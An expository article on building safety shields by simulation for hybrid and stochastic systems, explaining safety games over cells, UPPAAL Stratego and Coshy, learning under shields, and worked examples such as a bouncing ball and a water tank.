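# Safety Shields Built by Simulation for Hybrid and Stochastic Systems

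## Shields, safety games and hybrid systems

A shield is a rule that gives, for each state of a system, the set of actions a controller may take if the system is to stay safe. The controller is usually a program that learned by trial and error, so nobody can guarantee what it will do in every situation. The shield blocks only its unsafe choices. Computer scientists can compute an exact shield for a system with finitely many states, provided there are not too many. But a car or an oil pump has speeds or volumes that change continuously, switches that act instantly, and unpredictable disturbances. Systems that mix continuous change with sudden jumps are called hybrid, and computing an exact shield for one is usually infeasible. Researchers at Aalborg University in Denmark therefore build shields from simulations, using tools from UPPAAL, a software suite for modelling and verifying systems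 in which timing matters.

### Learning, penalties and shields

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by letting it act in an environment. After each action, the agent receives a new state and a numerical reward or cost. Over many attempts, it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the aim of maximizing its expected total reward.

Penalising a learning agent for accidents does not guarantee safety, as Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) explain in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The agent has to try actions to learn what they do, so it will have accidents while it learns. Even afterwards, nothing rules out an unsafe choice, partly because the agent optimises an expected value, which is an average, and gains elsewhere can outweigh a rare disaster. Larger penalties make accidents rarer, but they also distort the task the agent was meant to learn.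 According to Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, the result can be a controller that is neither safe nor optimal.

Shields began in hardware design. In 2015, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues proposed in *Shield Synthesis* that a small extra component, the shield, be attached to a circuit too complex to verify. Their example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The controller may respond to sensors, pedestrian buttons and the weather, but the shield enforces only three safety properties: the two roads never have green together, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both have red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. A shield must guarantee correctness, meaning that the properties hold whatever the circuit does, and minimum interference, meaning that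 the shield changes an output only when it must and as little as possible.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, extended the idea to learning agents. They stress that a shield has to plan ahead. A car heading for a cliff must brake long before the edge, so the shield has to forbid every state from which going over is unavoidable, even if nothing looks wrong yet. This requires a model of the environment, though a rough one may be enough. The 2018 conference version uses the example of a hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. The shield's model must include the rates at which water leaves (0 to 1 litre per second) and enters when the valve is open (1 to 2 litres per second), but it can omit how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which is what the agent has to learn.

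The model may be rough, but it must allow everything the real system can do. Koenighofer and colleagues warn that if a model marks a dangerous state as harmless, the shield will let the agent enter it. Models also take a lot of work to write, and Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, give this as one reason why reinforcement-learning researchers have made little use of shields.

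The terms "pre-shield" and "post-shield" are used in two ways, which matters when comparing results across papers. Brorholt and colleagues use them for when the shield is applied. Their pre-shield is active during learning, so the agent picks the best of the actions the shield allows and never practises an unsafe one. Their post-shield is added after learning and replaces any unsafe choice by the trained agent with a safe one. Other authors use the terms for the shield's position in the loop. For Pranger and Könighofer, a pre-shield maps a state to a set of allowed actions, a post-shield maps a state and the agent's chosen action to the action to execute, and either can operate while the agent is still learning.

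A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, and only some algorithms have a version that does. A post-shield can be added to any agent, but because the agent learned its policy without the shield, a correction in the middle of a tuned sequence of actions can spoil the rest.

### The bouncing ball

The running example in this literature is a ball that a player must keep bouncing. Its state consists of its height p, in metres, and its velocity v, which is positive when the ball rises. Between events the ball is in free fall, so p′ = v and v′ = −9.81. When it reaches the ground, its velocity changes sign and is multiplied by a random factor between 0.85 and 0.97. In Brorholt and colleagues' version, the ball starts at rest from a random height between 7 and 10 metres.

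Every 0.1 seconds the player chooses whether to hit the ball. A hit works only if the ball is at a height of at least 4 metres. If the ball is falling at 4 m/s or slower, the hit sends it down at exactly 4 m/s; if it is falling faster, the hit does nothing. If the ball is rising at velocity v, the hit sends it down with a random velocity between −v − 4 and −0.9v − 4, so a ball rising at 5 m/s is sent down at 8.5 to 9 m/s. The unsafe states are those in which the ball is dead, meaning that it is within a centimetre of the ground and its speed is at most 1 m/s.

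It can become impossible to keep a ball bouncing well before it stops. Suppose the player hits a ball at its peak of exactly 4 metres, sending it down at 4 m/s. It reaches the ground at 9.7 m/s, and the worst bounce sends it back up at 8.3 m/s. It then climbs to only about 3.5 metres, which is too low for the player to hit, and each later bounce is lower still. A shield that intervened only at the last moment would be useless here. It has to make the player hit earlier, while the ball is still rising fast enough.

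The ball example also shows that penalties don't guarantee safety. The player receives a penalty of 1 for each hit and 1,000 for each dead ball, and a run lasts 120 seconds. Brorholt and colleagues used UPPAAL STRATEGO, the UPPAAL family's reinforcement learning tool, to search for a strategy with a low total penalty. It found one that needs about 48 hits per run and can still lose the ball. Even a perfect learner could accept some risk of losing the ball, because using one fewer hit per run on average lowers the expected penalty by 1, while losing the ball in one extra run out of two thousand raises it by only 0.5.

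A model of this kind is a hybrid Markov decision process: a hybrid system with random behaviour in which a controller repeatedly chooses among finitely many actions. Its formal definition has the following parts, with the ball's values in brackets:

- a bounded set of states in k dimensions (height and velocity, so k = 2) and a finite set of actions (hit, no hit);
- a period P between decisions (0.1 seconds);
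- a rule, possibly random, for the immediate effect of an action (the new velocity after a hit);
- a stochastic hybrid system that runs until the next decision, with differential equations for the continuous motion, a distribution for the time of the next jump, and a distribution for the state after it (free fall and the bounce).

The last three together determine a probability density T(s, a)(s′) for the system's state s′ at the next decision if the controller takes action a in state s. The model also includes costs, which play no part in the shield. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that no longer requires a fixed period. In that paper, the ball enters a separate discrete state, Stop, when it bounces too slowly, so "safe" means that the ball never reaches Stop.

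### The safety game over cells

The ball has infinitely many states, so no computer can store a list of allowed actions for each. A partition solves this by dividing the state space into finitely many boxes, or cells, each covering a small range of heights and a small range of velocities. Every state belongs to exactly one cell, so the shield needs only one list of allowed actions per cell.

For cells C and C′, the notation C –a→ C′ means that action a can take the system from some state in C to some state in C′ by the next decision. Formally, T(s, a)(s′) > 0 for some s in C and some s′ in C′. The relation does not include the probability of the move.

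These moves define a safety game between two players. The controller picks an action a in the current cell C, and an opponent picks any cell C′ with C –a→ C′. The controller loses as soon as play enters a cell that contains an unsafe state, and wins if this never happens. The opponent's choice accounts for both the randomness of the bounce and the ball's unknown starting point within the cell.

A safe cell is a cell from which the controller can win. To compute the safe cells, let Safe₀ be the set of cells that lie entirely within the safe states. Then Safe is the largest set of cells that satisfies the equation

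Safe = Safe₀ ∩ { C : for some action a, every C′ with C –a→ C′ belongs to Safe }.

The set of safe cells appears on both sides of the equation, so it is called a fixed point. A cell is safe if it contains no unsafe state and has at least one action after which every possible next cell is also safe. The definition uses the largest such set because the empty set also satisfies the equation and would yield a shield that permits no actions.

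The computation works backwards from the unsafe cells. It starts with Safe₀ and removes every cell in which each action has some possible successor outside the set. This may leave other cells without a good action, so the step is repeated until no more cells are removed. With finitely many cells this must end, and Tarski's fixed-point theorem ensures that the result is the largest solution. For the ball, the early rounds remove cells where it is slow and near the ground, and later rounds remove cells from which it will become too slow some bounces later.

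The safe cells give the shield directly. In cell C, the most permissive shield allows

{ a : every C′ with C –a→ C′ belongs to Safe },

that is, every action whose possible successors are all safe cells. Any other winning strategy for the game allows the same actions in the safe cells or fewer. This is minimum interference in the setting of games, and *Shield Synthesis* already obtained its shields by solving safety games. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives the idea a formal footing: whenever the controller can win a safety game at all, a minimally correct pre-shield exists, and the most permissive winning strategy supplies it. For the ball, Brorholt and colleagues found that in most of the state space either both actions are safe or the ball is already lost. Only in a small area between must the shield insist on a hit. Everywhere else that is safe, the agent is free to save its strokes.

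### From the finite game back to the ball

A theorem in both the 2023 and the 2025 paper turns a shield for the cells into a shield for the ball itself. It states that if ν is a shield for the exact finite game, then the rule "in state s, allow whatever ν allows in the cell of s" is a shield for the original system.

Suppose the ball is in state s, in a safe cell, and the agent takes an allowed action a. Let s′ be any state the ball can be in at the next decision. Because a can take the ball from s to s′, the game contains a move from the cell of s to the cell of s′. The shield allows a only if every such move leads to a safe cell, so the cell of s′ is safe. The same argument applies at every later decision.

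The proof relies only on the game including every move the real system can make. The game may also include moves the real system cannot make, such as the opponent shifting the ball within its cell at each turn. A game with coarse cells can therefore classify states as unsafe when an exact analysis would find them safe. Such errors restrict the agent more than necessary but do not make it less safe. The theorem covers only the states at which the controller decides. If a system could become unsafe and recover between two decisions, this definition would miss the violation, so the modeller has to make the model record it in its state.

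### Why nobody can compute the exact game

The finite game is easy to solve but hard to construct. Constructing it means determining, for all cells C and C′ and every action a, whether C –a→ C′ holds. This is a reachability problem, and the answer depends on infinitely many starting states and all the random outcomes from each.

For the ball, the question can be answered in principle. The height during free fall is a polynomial in time, so one can write "some state in C leads to C′" as a formula about real numbers with two cases: either the ball flies for 0.1 seconds and ends up in C′, or it hits the ground within that time, loses a fraction of its speed between the permitted limits, and flies on into C′. Tarski gave a procedure that decides every such formula. It may need doubly exponential time, so the running time can grow like 2 raised to the power 2ⁿ for a formula of size n.

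The ball is an easy case. If the motion involves trigonometric functions, for example, the problem becomes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every such question correctly. The problem is also undecidable for hybrid systems in general, so a tool that accepts arbitrary nonlinear models, as the UPPAAL tools do, cannot in general compute the relation exactly. It could instead compute a set guaranteed to include everything the system can reach. The theorem would still hold despite the extra moves. But Brorholt and colleagues tried this on the ball and concluded that it does not scale, even though the ball's equations are linear and therefore easier to handle.

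Their alternative is to find the moves between cells by simulation. They pick finitely many starting states in each cell, run the model from each until the next decision, and record a move to every cell in which a run ends. This is fast and works for anything that can be simulated. Every recorded move is real if the simulator is numerically sound, but the record may lack moves that the system can make, which is the dangerous kind of error. The proof above needed all possible moves, so the theorem does not apply to a sampled shield, which is one computed from such a record.

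Its designers offer evidence from further simulation instead of proof. Statistical model checking uses many simulated runs to estimate the probability that a system has some property, and gives a confidence interval for the estimate. David, Larsen and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical Model Checking for Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, applied the technique to hybrid models in UPPAAL. They tested it on an earlier bouncing ball, which was thrown against a wall and hit at random moments. They estimated the probability that the ball would be at a height of 4 or more at some point between 12 and 20 time units after the throw. After 738 runs, the estimate was between 0.44 and 0.55, with 95% confidence.

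## How UPPAAL Stratego combines safety synthesis with learning

For most hybrid systems, nobody can construct the exact safety game, but a computer can solve it exactly if the only continuous quantities that matter for safety are elapsed times. UPPAAL Stratego uses such a solution to restrict a learning controller. It first removes all probabilities and costs from the model and computes which actions are safe. It then learns from simulated runs which safe actions have the lowest average cost.

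David, Jensen and colleagues presented the tool in *Uppaal Stratego* in 2015. It combines the UPPAAL model checker, UPPAAL Tiga for solving timed games, UPPAAL SMC for statistical model checking, and a learning method published a year earlier. The set of safe actions works as a pre-shield because the learner only tries actions within it.

### Meeting a deadline at the lowest average cost

The learning method comes from David, Jensen and colleagues, in *On Time with Minimal Expected Cost!* (2014), and their opening example is small enough to solve by hand. A process begins with a step that takes between 0 and 100 time units, with every duration equally likely, and costs nothing. The controller then has three ways to finish:

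| Choice | Duration | Cost per time unit | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 60 to 120 | 3 | 270 |
| b | 20 to 140 | 2 | 160 |
| w (wait) | 90 to 100 | 4 | 380 |

Without a deadline, the controller should always choose b. Now suppose the process must finish within 210 time units. If the first step took t units, b is safe only when t + 140 ≤ 210, or t ≤ 70. Choice a is safe up to t = 90. Waiting is always safe, because the two steps then take at most 200 units in total. A controller that always chose b would miss the deadline in about 4% of runs.

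The most permissive strategy therefore offers all three choices up to t = 70, a and w up to t = 90, and only w after that. (It also lets the controller delay a or b for a while if time remains, but delay costs 4 per unit.) Taking the cheapest safe choice each time gives an average cost of

0.7 × 160 + 0.2 × 270 + 0.1 × 380 = 204.

This is the lowest average cost of any strategy that meets the deadline in every run. When UPPAAL Tiga is used alone to find a strategy that meets the deadline, it returns "always wait", which has a cost of 380.

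In the example, the limit on time holds in the worst case, while the cost is only an average. This is because finding a strategy that keeps the accumulated cost below a limit in every run is undecidable in general, whereas the same problem for time is decidable.

### Timed games and zones

A timed game has locations joined by edges, and a set of clocks. All clocks advance at the same rate, and an edge can reset a clock to zero. Conditions on the clocks determine when play can follow an edge and how long it can stay in a location. The controller controls some edges and an opponent controls the rest. In the example above, the opponent decides how long each step takes and may always pick the most harmful duration.

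Stratego derives this timed game from the full model by removing the costs and probabilities. Removing the costs doesn't change what the system can do, because costs in these models only record a run without influencing it. Removing the probabilities means that a value uniformly distributed between 0 and 100 becomes any value between 0 and 100. A strategy that wins the timed game is therefore safe in every run of the random model, however improbable.

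Clocks take infinitely many values, so Tiga works with sets of values called zones. A zone contains all clock values that satisfy certain bounds on single clocks and on differences between two clocks, such as x ≤ 100 and x − y ≤ 30. Zones suit clocks because time advances all clocks equally and leaves their differences unchanged. If the system starts anywhere in a zone, the values it can reach as time passes form another zone, and so do the values after a clock is reset. The computer can store each zone as a small table of bounds and calculate its successors exactly, without sampling. It can therefore construct a game that includes every move of the real system, as Section 1's theorem requires.

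*Efficient On-the-fly Algorithms for the Analysis of Timed Games* (Cassez, David and colleagues, 2005) gave an algorithm that explores zones as needed and can stop long before covering the whole state space. *UPPAAL-Tiga* (Behrmann, Cougnard and colleagues, 2007) reported that the prototype had become a full tool. Tiga produces the expensive "always wait" strategy because it stops as soon as it has a winning strategy.

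For learning, Stratego needs the most permissive strategy, and not every objective has one. Safety objectives do, because a controller can switch between two safe strategies at any moment and stay safe. An objective such as "finish eventually" does not, because although postponing the work once is harmless, a strategy that always permits one more postponement permits never finishing. A deadline solves this problem, because "finish by time 210" amounts to the safety property that the clock never passes 210 with the process unfinished.

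### Naming strategies and building on them

Stratego users write queries, which can store a strategy under a name. A later query can add the word "under" and that name to analyse or improve the system while the controller follows the strategy. In an example on the UPPAAL website, a traveller named Kim has to get from Aalborg to Sydney within an hour; the model's distances are not realistic. A bike takes 42 to 45 minutes. A car takes 20 minutes if the traffic is light, but with probability 1/11 Kim gets stuck and may need up to 140 minutes. A train takes up to 35 minutes after a wait of up to 6 minutes, but with probability 1/11 it is cancelled, and Kim can then wait for another or go home and choose again.

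The main queries are:

```
strategy GoSafe = control: A<> Kim.Sydney && time<=60
strategy GoFastSafe = minE (trip) [<=200] : <> Kim.Sydney under GoSafe
Pr[<=60](<> Kim.Sydney) under GoFastSafe
E[<=200; 500] (max: trip) under GoFastSafe
```

The first query has Tiga compute a strategy, GoSafe, under which every run reaches Sydney within 60 minutes. For the second, Stratego learns a strategy to minimise the expected trip time, using only choices that GoSafe permits and simulations of at most 200 minutes. The third query estimates the probability of arriving on time under the learned strategy, and the fourth estimates its average trip time from 500 runs. For comparison, the website also includes a strategy called GoFast, which is learned without the GoSafe restriction.

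| Strategy | Probability of arriving within 60 minutes | Average trip in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | about 0.97 | about 28 |
| GoSafe | 1 (verified) | about 33 |
| GoFast | about 0.94 | 15.4 |
| GoFastSafe | above 0.99 (estimated) | 22.4 |

Under GoFast, the commuter takes the car and risks an occasional traffic jam. With GoFastSafe, the commuter mostly takes the train and goes back for the bike if necessary. GoSafe is slow because it only specifies which choices are permitted, and Stratego evaluates it by choosing among them at random.

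In the last row, the query for GoFastSafe returns an estimate because UPPAAL's exact model checker can examine only strategies written in terms of zones, and learned strategies have a different form. The guarantee comes from GoSafe and is stronger than the evidence from even a million successful simulations. GoFastSafe makes only choices that GoSafe permits, and every run made of such choices arrives on time.

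Users can chain such steps further. In the 2015 paper, four people share a newspaper, each reading its sections in a different order. The authors first compute a strategy that lets one reader catch a plane within an hour. They find that a second reader cannot be sure of joining him under this strategy, so they optimise the chances of a third. Finally, they estimate how likely the fourth is to finish under the optimised strategy. Users can also save a strategy to a file and load it later, according to UPPAAL's *Syntax of Strategy Queries*.

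### Learning from the cheapest runs

Stratego's original learning method improves a strategy in rounds. It starts from the most permissive strategy and gives every permitted choice the same probability. Each round then has four steps:

1. Simulate a batch of runs under the current strategy.
2. Keep the runs with the lowest total cost.
3. Raise the probability of the choices made in those runs, in the situations where the controller made them.
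4. Turn the result into a strategy with one fixed choice per state, and estimate its cost from new runs.

If several rounds in a row bring no improvement, the method returns to equal probabilities and tries again, keeping the best strategy found so far. It searches only "non-lazy" strategies, under which the controller either acts at once or waits for the environment to move, so the method doesn't have to learn how long to delay each action.

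David and colleagues tried three ways of recording which choices worked at which clock values: an average point with a measure of spread, a logistic regression, and a tree that repeatedly splits the range of a clock. On the deadline example, all three found strategies with estimated costs between 203.7 and 206.3. The optimum is 204, and random permitted choices cost about 404. An estimate from 2,000 runs can fall slightly below the optimum. On three small scheduling problems that other researchers had solved exactly, the method found the same strategies in under 70 seconds. The exact computation had taken between 3 minutes and almost two and a half hours.

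The experiments also show that guaranteeing a deadline can raise the average cost. In one larger scheduling problem, the best learned strategy had an average cost of 2,213 without a deadline and 2,765 with the tightest deadline that Tiga could guarantee. In another, the averages were 3,642 and 6,307.

Keeping only the best-scoring runs has a drawback, because a run can score well through luck. A reckless choice that usually ends badly may still appear in many of the best runs. Larsen (2019) acknowledges in *Synthesis of Safe, Optimal and Compact Strategies for Stochastic Hybrid Games* that the method can get stuck in a local optimum and is not guaranteed to converge to the best strategy.

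### Learning a cost for each region

*Teaching Stratego to Play Ball* (Jaeger, Jensen and colleagues, 2019) replaced the earlier method with two algorithms that learn from all runs, good and bad. For every action and every region of the state space, both algorithms estimate a Q-value, which is the expected cost of taking the action there and playing as well as possible afterwards. They start with one region covering the whole state space and split it as they learn, separately for each action. This is called online partition refinement.

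After each simulated run, the Q-learning version works backwards through its steps. Suppose the controller took action a in region R, paid a cost c, and arrived in region R′. The algorithm then updates its estimate:

Q(a, R) ← (1 − 1/F) · Q(a, R) + (1/F) · (c + the lowest Q-value of any action in R′).

F counts how often the controller has taken action a in R, up to a fixed maximum. If the old estimate is 40, F is 10, the step's cost is 1 and the best action in R′ has a Q-value of 49, the new estimate is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 50 = 41. The maximum on F keeps the weight of new samples from approaching zero, so the influence of early runs, when the controller chose poorly, gradually fades. In the next run, the controller tries actions with lower updated Q-values more often.

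The algorithm decides where to split by keeping one candidate cut per dimension in every region, such as one by height and one by velocity for the bouncing ball. It records the average, variance and number of the sampled costs on each side of a cut. One statistic, modelled on the t-test, compares the two averages. Another, modelled on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the two distributions and can detect a difference in spread. Sampled costs fluctuate and successive samples depend on each other, so the algorithm keeps a running score instead of splitting after a single positive result. Older results count for less and less, and the algorithm splits the region once the score passes a threshold. Each half then starts with the average already recorded for it.

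M-learning, the other version, first builds a small model of the system by recording how often each action leads from one region to another and the average cost of the move. It then computes an action's Q-value as an average over the regions the action can lead to, weighted by the observed frequencies. Jaeger and colleagues found that Q-learning takes less computation per run, while M-learning generally needs fewer runs.

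A single clock x between 0 and 10 illustrates the problem. The aim is to get above 9. In each round the controller either resets x to zero at no cost or keeps its value at a cost of 15. The clock then runs to a random point between its current value and 10, at a cost of 2 per time unit. Choosing at random has an average cost of about 81.7, compared with about 51.9 for resetting whenever x is at most 7. The learning algorithms found a strategy that resets whenever x is at most 4.8, with an average cost of about 48.2, and expressing it required only one useful cut in the range of x.

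### How far the convergence argument reaches

Two theorems support the use of regions. The first applies to any fixed partition whose regions each lie wholly inside or wholly outside the goal. States in the same region can behave differently, so each move between regions has a range of possible probabilities and costs. Computing with the most favourable values gives a lower bound on the optimal expected cost, and computing with the least favourable values gives an upper bound. For the clock example with the regions 0 to 5, 5 to 9 and 9 to 10, the bounds are 23.6 and 152, which enclose 48.2 very loosely.

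According to the second theorem, both bounds converge to the optimal cost as the regions shrink towards zero size, if runs have a bounded number of steps and probabilities and costs vary continuously with the state. Jaeger and colleagues write that all their test models meet these conditions. This claim is hard to reconcile with their bouncing ball model, where a hit has no effect below a certain height and full effect just above it.

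The theorems show that a fine enough partition can represent a near-optimal strategy, but not that the learning algorithms will make the right splits or estimate the Q-values correctly. The bounds require the exact extremes of the probabilities and costs, which no algorithm can compute for stochastic hybrid systems in general. Jaeger and colleagues leave open whether online refinement converges and turn to experiments.

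They compared the new algorithms with the 2014 methods on several models, repeating each experiment 50 times and evaluating every learned strategy on 1,000 runs. The setup favoured the older methods, which received extra runs to check their progress and were represented by their best variant on each model. The table gives the median cost after 10,000 training runs.

| Model | Best 2014 method | Q-learning | M-learning |
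|---|---|---|---|
| One bouncing ball | 160 | 40 | 39 |
| Three bouncing balls | 9,283 | 128 | 250 |
| Floor heating | 310 | 278 | 267 |
| Highway with three cars | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Highway with four cars | 71 | 22 | 12 |

The gains are largest for the balls, where more training did not reliably improve the older methods. With three cars on the highway, however, an older method had a median cost of 0 after 100 runs, and the new algorithms were still behind after 10,000. The older methods also did better on floor heating when there was little training. The new algorithms were faster, with Q-learning taking 191 seconds for 1,000 floor-heating runs and M-learning 205, compared with 287 for the older method.

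Online partition refinement is now part of Stratego's learning queries. According to the UPPAAL documentation, users can also choose which variables the learner observes. Observing fewer variables can make learning much faster and the strategy simpler, but the result may not converge to the optimum.

### Why splitting regions does not make a controller safe

The learner's regions and the cells of a safety game are both boxes in the state space, but they serve different purposes. The learner splits a region when the sampled costs on the two sides of a cut differ measurably. A safety game has to account for every move out of a cell, including moves so rare that they barely affect the average cost.

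Suppose an action is harmless in nearly all of a region but causes a crash from one small corner, which the system reaches once in 100,000 runs. The crash will probably not occur in 10,000 training runs. The recorded results then look alike on both sides of every cut, so nothing prompts the learner to split off the corner. Its estimate for the region may be quite accurate even though the action is unsafe. More training makes the crash more likely to appear, but even then the learner only adds a penalty to an average.

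Jaeger and colleagues say that they do not directly address the safety of learned strategies. Their ball example has no safe strategy to restrict the learner, only a heavy cost for losing a ball. When a learning query refers to a safe strategy, as GoFastSafe does, safety depends entirely on that strategy. All the learner's cost estimates can then be wrong without causing an accident, though the result may waste time or money. Refining a partition for safety requires other criteria, based on possible moves rather than average costs.

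### When safety depends on more than clocks

Stratego's learning step can handle more kinds of models than its synthesis step. Learning needs only a simulator, and David and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that it would work for hybrid models if one left out the synthesis step. Tiga's exact synthesis needs clocks because the argument for zones relies on all variables advancing at the same rate. A temperature or velocity that follows a differential equation does not do that.

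Stratego can include such variables in a model, but it uses them only in simulation and hides them during synthesis. A user therefore cannot directly ask Tiga to keep the real temperature below a limit. An expert first has to describe the danger using clocks and whole numbers, which a timed game can express. For example, the adaptive cruise control model on the UPPAAL website replaces the continuous distance between two cars with an integer that it updates once a second.

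Suppose, for example, that an expert assumes a 100-litre tank loses at most 1 litre per second. A full tank would then take at least 100 seconds to run dry, so the expert can leave out the water level and use a clock that measures the time since the last refill. Tiga will correctly prove that refilling every 90 seconds is safe in this timed game. But if the real outflow can reach 1.25 litres per second, the tank can be empty after 80 seconds, and the proof does not apply to it.

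Tiga does not check that the abstraction covers everything the real system can do. The expert has to prove this separately or rely on comparisons by simulation, which brings back the uncertainty that exact synthesis was meant to remove. Cautious assumptions can also make the controller refill more often than it needs to. If the expert assumes an outflow of 2 litres per second, the controller has to refill at least every 50 seconds even when nobody is using water. With still more cautious assumptions, Tiga may find no safe strategy.

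Brorholt and colleagues note that earlier studies of cruise control relied on a safety strategy that experts had carefully designed, and say their own method avoids this work. They keep Stratego's learning but replace the synthesis step before it with a shield built by sampling, which limits what the learner may do. The query language has a separate keyword for each kind of synthesis. According to UPPAAL's *Syntax of Controller Synthesis*, "control" requests an exact solution of a timed game, while "acontrol", available only in the Coshy version, requests an approximate one. For "acontrol", the user must supply the range of every variable that affects safety and how many intervals to divide each continuous one into.

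## Building a finite safety game from simulations

UPPAAL Coshy's approximate query builds on the sampling algorithm that Brorholt and colleagues published in 2023. The approach began in Brorholt's 2022 master's thesis, *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems*. Brorholt first tried to derive formulas for the bouncing ball's moves between cells. This worked while the ball stayed in the air, but when it could also hit the ground before the next decision, the mathematics program Maple produced intermediate equations hundreds of lines long and no usable answer. Brorholt then simulated the ball from many points in each cell instead, and called this the "barbaric" method, a term credited to the computer scientist Oded Maler.

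### The algorithm

The user chooses a range for each of the k variables, a cell size, and a number n of supporting points per dimension. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Divide the range of each variable into intervals. Each combination of intervals, one per variable, is a cell.
2. Mark every cell that contains an unsafe state.
3. Place n evenly spaced values per dimension in each cell, which gives n to the power k supporting points.
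4. For each supporting point and each action, apply the action's immediate effect and simulate the system for one control period.
5. Record a move, under that action, from the starting cell to the cell where the simulation ends.
6. Solve the safety game with the recorded moves, and take its most permissive shield.

For the ball, n = 4 gives 16 supporting points per cell, one for each combination of four heights and four velocities. While the ball flies freely, the square of starting points becomes a parallelogram of end points, because a ball that starts faster travels further in the same time. The parallelogram usually overlaps several cells, and the algorithm records a move to each cell that contains an end point.

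One simulation shows only one outcome of a random event such as a bounce. The user can therefore either have the algorithm repeat each simulation m times or supply the worst outcome by hand.

To solve the game, Brorholt's program stores one whole number per cell that encodes the actions still allowed there. It passes over the cells repeatedly, deleting actions, until a pass changes nothing. Every pass uses the same moves, so the program runs all the simulations beforehand and keeps the results in memory.

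### A tank worked by hand

Suppose a tank is safe only while its level is in the range [0, 4). At each decision, the controller either fills the tank, which raises the level by 2.5, or drains it, which lowers the level by 1.5.

With cells of width 1, there are four cells. Two supporting points per cell, one at the lower end and one just below the upper end, give these moves:

| Cell | Fill leads to | Drain leads to |
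|---|---|---|
| [0, 1) | [2, 3) or [3, 4) | outside |
| [1, 2) | [3, 4) or outside | [0, 1) or outside |
| [2, 3) | outside | [0, 1) or [1, 2) |
| [3, 4) | outside | [1, 2) or [2, 3) |

In the cell [1, 2), for example, filling takes the lower point from 1 to 3.5 and the upper point from just under 2 to just under 4.5, which is an overflow. Draining takes the lower point to −0.5.

The algorithm initially treats all four cells as safe. The first pass removes [1, 2), because both actions can take the level out of range. The second removes [2, 3) and [3, 4), where filling overflows the tank and draining can lead to [1, 2). The third removes the last cell, [0, 1), where draining empties the tank and filling leads to [2, 3) or [3, 4). The algorithm therefore finds no shield.

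With cells of width 0.5, there are eight cells, and each action moves a whole cell exactly onto another. Filling raises the level by five cells, and draining lowers it by three. Filling therefore keeps the level in range only from the three lowest cells, and draining only from the other five. Since every cell has a safe action, no pass removes a cell. The shield allows only filling below 1.5 and only draining from 1.5 up.

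The tank was always controllable, but the wider cells made it seem uncontrollable. At a level of 1.2 only filling is safe, and at 1.8 only draining is safe. Both levels lie in the cell [1, 2), and a shield allows the same actions everywhere in a cell, so no action is safe for the whole cell. A cell boundary at 1.5 separates the two levels and removes the conflict.

A cell such as [1, 1.5) does not include 1.5, so its upper supporting point must lie slightly below 1.5. If the program placed the upper points exactly on the boundaries, filling from 1.5 would take the level to 4, and the first pass would remove [1, 1.5). The removals would then spread to all eight cells. Coshy avoids this by subtracting a small number from the highest value in each dimension.

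In this example, two points per cell find every possible move, but a single point per cell would miss some of them.

### What the simulations cost

The algorithm tries every action from every supporting point in every cell, and repeats each trial m times. The number of simulations is therefore

cells × actions × nᵏ × m.

The tank needs 4 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 16 simulations with cells of width 1, and 32 with cells of width 0.5. The number of variables k affects both the number of simulations per cell and the number of cells. With b intervals per variable, there are bᵏ cells, and the formula becomes actions × m × (b × n)ᵏ. Adding a variable with 100 intervals and n = 3 multiplies the number of simulations by 300.

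The times that Brorholt and colleagues reported for the bouncing ball in 2023 show how this number translates into computing time. They used a desktop processor and about 900,000 cells of width 0.02. The second column of the table follows from the formula, with two actions and m = 1.

| Supporting points per cell | Simulations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 million | 1 min 50 s |
| 16 | 29 million | 2 min 14 s |
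| 64 | 115 million | 4 min 2 s |
| 256 | 461 million | 11 min 3 s |

These times fit a straight line closely. Each additional million simulations takes about 1.2 seconds, and about 100 seconds do not depend on the number of points. This fixed part presumably includes solving the game. Halving the cell width to 0.01 quadruples the number of cells, but the same calculation puts the fixed part at about 16 minutes, roughly ten times as long. For this model, halving the cell width adds much more time than doubling n from 2 to 4, which adds only 13% on the finer grid.

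The ball takes unusually little computation to simulate because free fall has an exact solution. Brorholt's simulator calculates the moment of impact from a quadratic equation instead of advancing the ball in tiny time steps. In the thesis, increasing the number of points per cell from 16 to 256 changed the shield in only 88 of 520,000 cells.

Brorholt and colleagues also used the tool JuliaReach to compute a provably safe shield for the ball. With cells of width 0.01, this took 41 hours, while the sampling algorithm with 16 points per cell took 19 minutes.

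### What the simulator must be able to do

The algorithm needs only a program that takes a state and an action and returns the state at the next decision. It doesn't use the system's equations directly, so the program can contain nonlinear equations, tables of measurements or compiled code whose workings the user doesn't know. Coshy, for example, accepts models that call external C libraries.

The user must, however, be able to start the simulator in any chosen state. This rules out a real plant, since nobody could set an oil tank to a prescribed level millions of times, and some of the states would be dangerous. Recordings of normal operation are also unsuitable, because they contain few or none of the states near an accident, which determine the shield. The simulator must also be fast. At one second per simulation, the 29 million runs in the table would take 11 months on a single processor.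 As with the timed abstractions for UPPAAL Tiga, errors in the model carry over to the shield, however many supporting points the user chooses.

### The UPPAAL Coshy query

For the 2023 experiments, Brorholt and colleagues wrote separate sampling code for each model and loaded the finished shield into UPPAAL Stratego. In 2025, Brorholt and colleagues presented UPPAAL Coshy, which does everything inside UPPAAL and works on any model written in UPPAAL's modeling language. Uppaal describes Coshy as a prototype, and its *Academic Licenses* page lists two releases, from July 2025 and May 2026, both based on a beta version of UPPAAL 5.1.

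This query computes a shield for the bouncing ball:

```
strategy shield = acontrol: A[] !Ball.Stop
    { v[-13, 13]:1300, p[0, 11]:550, Ball.location }
```

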